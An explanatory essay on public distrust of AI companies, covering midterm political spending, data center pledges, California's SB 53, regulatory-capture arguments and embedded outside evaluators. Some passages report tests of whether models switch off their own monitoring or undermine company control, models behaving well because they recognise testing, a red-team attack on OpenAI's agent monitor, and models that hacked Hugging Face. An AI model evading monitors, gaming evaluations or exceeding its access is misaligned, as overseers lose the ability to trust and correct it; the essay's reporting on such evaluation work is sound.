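The results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. They overstate the group's influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its money. Most of those in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. One of them, Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, lost even though the group spent more than $4 million on her campaign and Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points.

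Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when it spent $8 million in a New York Democratic primary opposing Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him, so spending alone does not explain the result. The win also hurt the network's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation, and the network's only named Democratic donor later said he would not give again.

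The election groups did not always try to change minds about AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one of Leading the Future's first advertisements supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, and praised "promoting American technology investment" without mentioning AI directly. Both networks also largely stayed out of the general election. An analysis by The Intercept, reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races by late October. The Intercept thought they had pulled back after seeing how the public felt about data centers and AI.

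Such spending can help donors even if it persuades no voters. It can get them a hearing with a new member of Congress, and a few grateful senators can block a bill. But politicians may still oppose the donors who supported them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

The public remained unconvinced, and about two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. The spending may also confirm people's suspicions, since voters who already distrust technology companies are unlikely to be reassured to learn that those companies are paying for politicians' campaigns. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) lists Democrats who won after campaigning against the industry, though it was a good year for Democrats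 generally.

### What companies have promised

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told CNBC that treating the hostility as a PR problem "would be tremendously misguided". She thinks companies need to address what people want instead of trying to win their support. Several companies have started to do this for data centers, at least on electricity and water.

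| Pledge | Electricity | Water and local benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (January 2026) | Ask regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers | Return more water than it withdraws, in the same water districts; train local workers; ask for no special tax breaks |
| Anthropic | Pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers; cover price rises they cause until new power supply is ready | Use water-efficient cooling; work with local leaders to share AI's benefits |
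| White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge (March 2026) | "Build, bring, or buy" all the energy needed and pay its full cost | Hire from local communities |

Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) contains all of these promises except the one on tax breaks, which comes from Trellis' *Microsoft’s plan to woo communities skeptical about AI data centers*. Microsoft also promised to publish its water use for each American region where it has data centers, which is useful because outsiders can tell whether the company has kept that promise. It is paying more than $25 million for water and sewer improvements near its data center in Leesburg, Virginia.

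In *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic says it will cover the cost of grid upgrades by paying higher monthly electricity charges, and will cut its data centers' power use when demand peaks. But the full commitments apply only to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's work. Where it leases space in existing data centers, it is "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. This could be a large exception, since Anthropic has long rented much of its computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google.

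The promise to cover price rises is also hard to check. Many data centers, factories and households buy power in the same market, so somebody has to estimate what the price would have been without Anthropic. The company says it will make that estimate with utilities and outside experts, but it gives no method and doesn't explain how the money would reach customers.

On the day of Zuckerberg's letter, Meta also announced a $1 billion fund for communities with data centers. According to Stan (2026), in *Meta pledged $1bn to towns. Its proof was a 1968 tax*, Zuckerberg's only worked example was a $50,000 bonus for teachers in Louisiana, funded by a sales tax dating from 1968. The teachers may well have gained from the data center, since construction brings in sales tax. But companies have to pay tax anyway, so the bonus is poor evidence of generosity.

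### Who can enforce the promises?

Nobody can enforce the White House pledge. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed it in March, and by late July it had about 200 signatories, including 23 Republican governors, according to The Guardian's *Environmentalists are rolling their eyes at Trump’s “ratepayer protection pledge”* (2026). Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, says it "does nothing to help consumers", because state utility commissions, not the White House, set electricity rates. Kleinman Center's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* adds that states have a reason to be lenient with data centers, since a state with strict rules may lose the investment to its neighbours.

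Some technology companies that had signed the pledge also opposed California legislation that would force them to keep it, according to a consumer lawyer quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Says AI Data Centers Pledge Will Make Power Bills 'Actually Come Down'*. They may have had reasonable objections to the details, but people would understandably doubt a promise from a company that fights a law requiring the same thing.

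The case of Duke Energy, a large utility, shows the difference enforcement can make. Duke joined the White House pledge on 23 July, and North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked it to make the commitment legally binding (McLaughlin (2026), in *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally binding*). Florida already had a law requiring large customers to bear their own full cost of service. In the first test of that law, state regulators rejected the rates that Duke's Florida company proposed for data centers. WUSF's *Regulators reject Duke’s data center rate structure* (2026) reports that the proposal left out some customers the law covers, and that Duke had not shown households would be protected. Duke must now submit a new plan.

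The same Florida law that protects people's bills also lets local governments keep data center proposals secret for up to 12 months. That secrecy allows the kind of private negotiation that makes people suspicious.

In August, Georgia regulators' staff approved a contract to supply OpenAI's data center with about as much power as three large nuclear reactors produce. The utility, Georgia Power, agreed not to charge other customers for lost revenue if OpenAI ended the contract early. It also promised that its next rates would put $15 of "downward pressure" on the average household's monthly bill. AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026) explains that the bill would be $15 lower than it would otherwise have been, so it could still rise. Environmental and consumer groups called the deal a step in the right direction, though the head of one group, Georgia Watch,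 complained that it was "full of 'ifs'".

In September, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would set national limits on the costs that data centers can shift to other electricity customers. Analysts cited in Howland (2026), *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, thought it would mostly reinforce what states were already doing.

### Why a binding promise might work better

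An advertisement asks people to believe a company, whereas an enforceable promise protects them even if they don't. Suppose a utility builds power lines for a data center that never opens, which adds $260 a year to a household's bill. The developer has promised to cover this. A resident who thinks there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word expects to lose $130 a year. If a very good advertisement raises that chance to 60%, she still expects to lose $104. But if the utility's contract makes the developer pay, she expects to lose nothing, whatever she thinks of the company. (A developer that goes bankrupt could still leave her with the bill, unless it had to put the money aside in advance.)

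In an October 2026 survey by Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what Americans expect of companies, 81% said that companies too often hide behind public declarations. The word "hide" makes the question leading, but most voters in the Rainey Center's poll also wanted Congress to write the White House pledge into law. Many people apparently prefer a law to a company's promise, even though they distrust politicians too.

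Only 9% of voters in the Rainey Center's poll knew that companies had signed the White House pledge, so advertising could at least tell people about protections that already exist. An advertisement that named a contract and the regulator enforcing it would be easier to believe than one about small-town life in Iowa.

A binding promise on electricity bills would still leave many objections unanswered. About two-thirds of people in Stephen Ansolabehere's survey expected a data center to raise local electricity prices, but this mattered less to their support than quality of life, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Towns can use a community benefits agreement, a contract between a developer and local people, to limit noise, water use and traffic. In the Rainey Center's poll, 66% of voters wanted to require one before construction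 starts. Such a contract can't do much for people who object to AI itself, but the AI Policy Institute's poll suggested that safety rules might.

Real projects provide little evidence. Regulators approved OpenAI's contract in Georgia after the utility improved the terms, but their approval doesn't show whether those terms satisfied residents. In Tucson, the developer of Project Blue redesigned it only after the council had voted, so nobody found out whether better terms would have changed the result. A better test would poll residents before and after a developer signs a binding agreement, and do the same in similar towns where the developer offers only a voluntary one.

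A successful agreement might not make people trust technology companies more, because a contract works by making people less vulnerable to the companies. A town could accept a data center on good terms and still distrust its owner, much as people sign leases with landlords they don't trust. Years of kept promises might change that, but most of these pledges are less than a year old.

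## Would regulation, outside testing or open models earn trust?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and they would rather have independent experts do the regulating than AI companies. Rules and outside tests might make people more willing to rely on AI, but there is little evidence they would improve people's opinion of the companies. Open models mainly help the minority of people who can run them.

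Amodei's argument for regulation was about power, and he did not claim that it would win back trust. He wrote that institutions can, at their best, "vest power in ideas rather than people", and compared them to the courts, which can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. But rules that limit the companies' power would matter for trust too, because people have less to fear from a company they distrust if someone else can stop it.

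### How size thresholds work

Amodei says Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and help their challengers. His main example is SB 53, a law on frontier AI that California passed in 2025. The law's requirements depend on whether a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whether its revenue in the previous year was above $500 million.

| Company | Model above the computing line? | Revenue | Main duties under SB 53 |
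|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with small models | No | $20 million | None |
| Bank with a small in-house model | No | $20 billion | None |
| Young frontier AI company | Yes | $300 million | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents |
| Anthropic | Yes | Far above $500 million | The same, plus publish a plan for catastrophic risks and summaries of its risk assessments |

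Amodei wrote that the law completely exempts companies below the threshold. This is slightly overstated, because the young frontier company in the table still has some duties. However, few companies with so little revenue can afford to train a model that large.

The threshold matters because much of the cost of following rules is the same for every company. Suppose that cost is $5 million a year. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to spend half its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic, with revenue running at $65 billion, would spend less than 0.01%. SB 53 spares the start-up that cost. But a company whose revenue has just passed $500 million would spend about 1% of it, a far larger share than Anthropic, and may be one of Anthropic's likelier challengers.

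Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that some start-ups dispute the idea that revenue thresholds free them from heavier burdens. For example, a large customer could ask a small supplier for the same safety documents it gets from a big one.

### Sacks's objections

David Sacks thinks Anthropic's proposals lead to regulatory capture, where a regulated industry bends the rules to its own advantage. In Kahn's summary of his argument, Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also sees the leading companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

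In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha defends Amodei by pointing out that he was already asking for rules when OpenAI was clearly ahead. That counts against the idea that he took up regulation to protect a lead, though a company in second place can also gain from rules that slow the leader.

The design of a rule is better evidence of regulatory capture than the motives of the person proposing it. SB 53's revenue threshold works against capture. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei and five other technology leaders signed with Donald Trump on 29 September, is more worrying. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as applying to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". The accord is voluntary, but its signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn it into law. If Congress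 did so without exempting small companies, a new frontier company would need the same internal checks, outside auditor and board committee as Google.

Sacks also objects to any agency that would license AI models. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long waits for testing and approval. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because those offices serve millions of drivers and only a handful of companies train frontier models. But waits could still be long if a small staff had to test every update.

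He also worries that the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. A better reply is that since 2023 China has made companies assess and register public chatbots before release, mainly to control political content. Chinese companies have continued to compete despite having something like a licensing office. Sacks may still be right that China won't test for the dangers that worry Amodei, in which case American companies would face a burden that Chinese ones did not.

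Kahn argued more broadly that regulated industries can thrive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although the computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to say that a sandwich shop there faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn admits that big chains probably find it easier to follow the rules, but thinks the public is better off with food safety laws. The example is less reassuring about competition than he suggests, because a city that loses 50 restaurants to regulation still has plenty, while customers would have very little choice if two or three frontier AI companies closed.

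### Testing before release

SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for more. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects new types of aircraft before they can carry passengers.

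The tests would cover four dangers. For cybersecurity, testers might record how far a model gets when told to break into a practice network. For biological weapons, they might compare how well untrained people plan the difficult steps with and without the model's help. For loss of control, they can give the model a chance to switch off its own monitoring and see whether it does. The fourth danger is that AI will speed up AI research, and with it the other three dangers, so testers would measure how much of a researcher's work the model can do alone.

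The results of outside testing depend heavily on what testers are allowed to see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, and this is hard for testers to detect unless they know how the company trained the model.

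Testing before release can also come too late. OpenAI was still testing the models that hacked Hugging Face in July, so a check on finished products would not have prevented the hack. To catch that sort of accident, outsiders need to be inside the company while it builds and tests its models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up. He committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "a great idea" and said "we will do the same" (quoted in Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

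Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents. It can require METR to remove details in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees.

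Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it can publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

In its announcement, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because a large bank gets whole teams of examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Another difference is that a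 bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups of assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than Altman had promised. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. But OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

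OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. This term is more useful than it looks, because if Apollo finds nothing wrong, readers will be able to judge how thoroughly it could investigate.

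Outside evaluators have already found things that the companies might have preferred to keep quiet. In an October study listed by METR, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In November, METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about using AI to speed up its own research. NPR reports that the findings worried people in the field and that some called for new regulation.

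Honest evaluators may therefore lower trust at first. Over time, a company that lets them publish unfavorable findings gives people a reason to believe the favorable ones, but only if the public hears about both. Few people will read a technical review by METR, so most will depend on journalists, who have good reason to report the alarming parts.

### A FINRA for AI

Experts told Reuters they doubted the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body that might solve this, and Amodei supports the idea. The body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American stockbrokers.

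Nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public has to join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, sets exams for brokers and inspects firms, and it can fine firms or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. A version for AI could assign evaluators to companies, decide what the evaluators may see and punish companies that refused to cooperate. It could also pay closer to industry salaries than a government agency can, which matters because few people know how to test a frontier model.

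Such a body might not reassure people who already suspect the industry, since the companies would fund their own regulator. FINRA's record gives them some grounds for doubt, because it and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his fraud, the largest of its kind in history. FINRA later said that Madoff had run the scheme in a part of the business it had no authority to inspect. Limited access could also cause an evaluator who may speak only to approved employees to miss something.

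The White House accord leaves companies more freedom than a body like FINRA would. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor and report to a board committee. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and AI Central adds that the accord names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

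### Open models

Baker's alternative was to spread AI as widely as possible, so that no company or politician controls it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has for years made a similar argument for open AI. In November 2025, responding to an Anthropic report on AI-assisted hacking, he accused people who warn about AI of scaring the public with dubious studies so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence".

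An open-weight model, which anyone can download, has advantages for a distrustful person. If she runs it on her own computer, its maker can't read her conversations, put advertisements in them or raise the price once she depends on it. She keeps the model even if the maker goes bankrupt. Like the protections in a binding contract, these don't depend on her trusting the company.

Most people can't run the best open-weight models themselves, though. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, and a typical laptop has less than a fiftieth of that. Smaller models fit on a laptop but are less capable. To use the best ones, most people would have to go through a company that owns the necessary chips and trust it with their data. They could leave that company more easily, however, because several companies can offer the same model.

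Amodei also thinks AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules are, because models improve with more computing. Open-weight models help "some", he writes, but they shift power towards whoever has the most chips, mostly the frontier AI companies and perhaps the chipmakers. This is a strong objection to Baker's hope that many AI systems would balance one another, because a company that can run a million times as many copies of the same model as anyone else still has far more power.

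Openness also makes some of the public's fears worse. If criminals use a model for hacking, a company can withdraw it if it runs on the company's own computers, but can't recall it once people have downloaded it. Users can also train away a downloaded model's safeguards. Amodei wants testers to examine open-weight models only when they come close to the frontier, which would leave most of them untested. Baker could answer that defenders need good open models too, as Hugging Face did in July.

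Pollsters seem not to have asked whether people would trust an AI model more if anyone could download it. Many people wouldn't know what the question meant, so openness would probably affect public trust only indirectly, through lower prices or approval from experts people trust.

### Whom do people want to set the rules?

Recent polls asked about this in different ways. The table combines results reported in Financial Express, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

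| Poll (2026) | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC and Generation Lab, August, ages 18 to 34 | Who should set the rules for AI? | Federal government 40%; independent expert body 36%; no regulation 8% |
| Navigator Research, October | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%; new federal agency 33%; AI companies 21%; international organisation 21%; none of those listed 17% |
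| Fox News, May, registered voters | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? | Technology industry 54%; federal government 51%; state governments 39% |

In Navigator's poll, 66% of people wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more. Navigator is a progressive group, but the Fox News poll had a similar result: 80% of voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

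The 54% who gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility don't necessarily contradict Navigator's 21%, because people can hold a company responsible for fixing the problems it causes without trusting it to write the rules.

Respondents to Navigator's poll chose independent experts most often, but fewer than half included them among their three choices. The experts may be popular partly because they are hypothetical. A real body would have a budget and an appointed chairman, and it would make decisions that one party disliked. Americans came to see public health agencies in partisan terms during the pandemic, even though those agencies employ many experts.

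### Wanting rules from a government you don't trust

The young people who chose the federal government in Generation Lab's poll mostly can't have done so out of general faith in it. Selker (2026), in *Just 13% of youth feel America is headed in the right direction*, reports that only 15% of Americans aged 18 to 29 trust the government to do the right thing all or most of the time. Even if all of them wanted it to set the rules for AI, they would make up less than half of the 40% who did. (The two polls covered slightly different ages, so this is a rough comparison.)

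This is less inconsistent than it sounds. Voters can remove a government but not the head of a technology company, such as Mark Zuckerberg. Someone who trusts neither companies nor politicians may also feel safer when each is watching the other than when companies are left alone. Amodei's comparison with the courts is similar, since people accept verdicts from judges they know nothing about because the judges have to follow public rules.

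That reasoning fails if people think the government and the companies are working together. Amodei's sentence listed companies and governments together among those people suspect, and the White House accord did little to separate them. The president and the company heads signed it together after a private meeting, and the companies would choose their own auditors. Zuckerberg said the accord should give people more confidence in the technology, but someone who already expects the powerful to be "cooking up some new way to screw them over" could easily conclude the opposite.

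Party loyalty is another obstacle. Almost no Democrats have high confidence in the presidency under Trump, so most would distrust an AI agency that answered to him, and Republicans could distrust one that answered to a Democrat. Many young people do not trust either party. In another poll, 36% of 18- to 34-year-olds chose neither when asked which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, more than chose the Democrats or the Republicans (Axios). This may be why 74% of voters liked the idea of a bipartisan AI agency, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

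People in other countries want independent oversight too. Majorities in all 11 countries covered by Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* supported an independent authority for generative AI in spring 2024, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Confidence in governments' ability to regulate AI varies much more. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a study by the consultancy KPMG in which 86% of people in China and 70% in India were confident in their government, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in the United Kingdom. The Chinese figure is hard to interpret because people there may be reluctant to criticise their government to a pollster.

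### Has oversight made people trust other industries?

Stewart and Tanner (2026), in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, argue that companies will regain young people's trust only through binding protections like those governments have introduced for earlier technologies. This is plausible, but they cite no case in which such protections measurably raised trust in an industry. The best-known examples suggest that oversight changes what people are willing to do more than what they think of companies.

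American drug companies, for example, must prove to the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it, a stricter requirement than anything Amodei proposes for AI. Americans take the drugs in huge numbers, but the industry remains unpopular, partly because of its prices, which the FDA doesn't set.

Bank deposit insurance shows that a guarantee can protect customers without requiring them to trust a company. Around 4,000 American banks failed in 1933, many after frightened customers rushed to withdraw their savings. The government began insuring deposits the following January, and only nine insured banks failed in 1934. People no longer had to judge whether their bank was honest, because they would get their money back either way. The guarantee still works today, although few Americans have high confidence in banks.

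For AI, this suggests that testing alone may earn less trust than a rule about who pays when something goes wrong. A person who can't judge METR's work could still understand that an AI company must compensate her if its model empties her bank account.

The FAA, Amodei's own model for regulation, relied too heavily on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX. It let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work, and Boeing did not fully explain to the agency how a new flight control system worked. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on certification. An AI company that decides what its evaluators may see is asking the public to accept oversight that also depends too much on the company being overseen.
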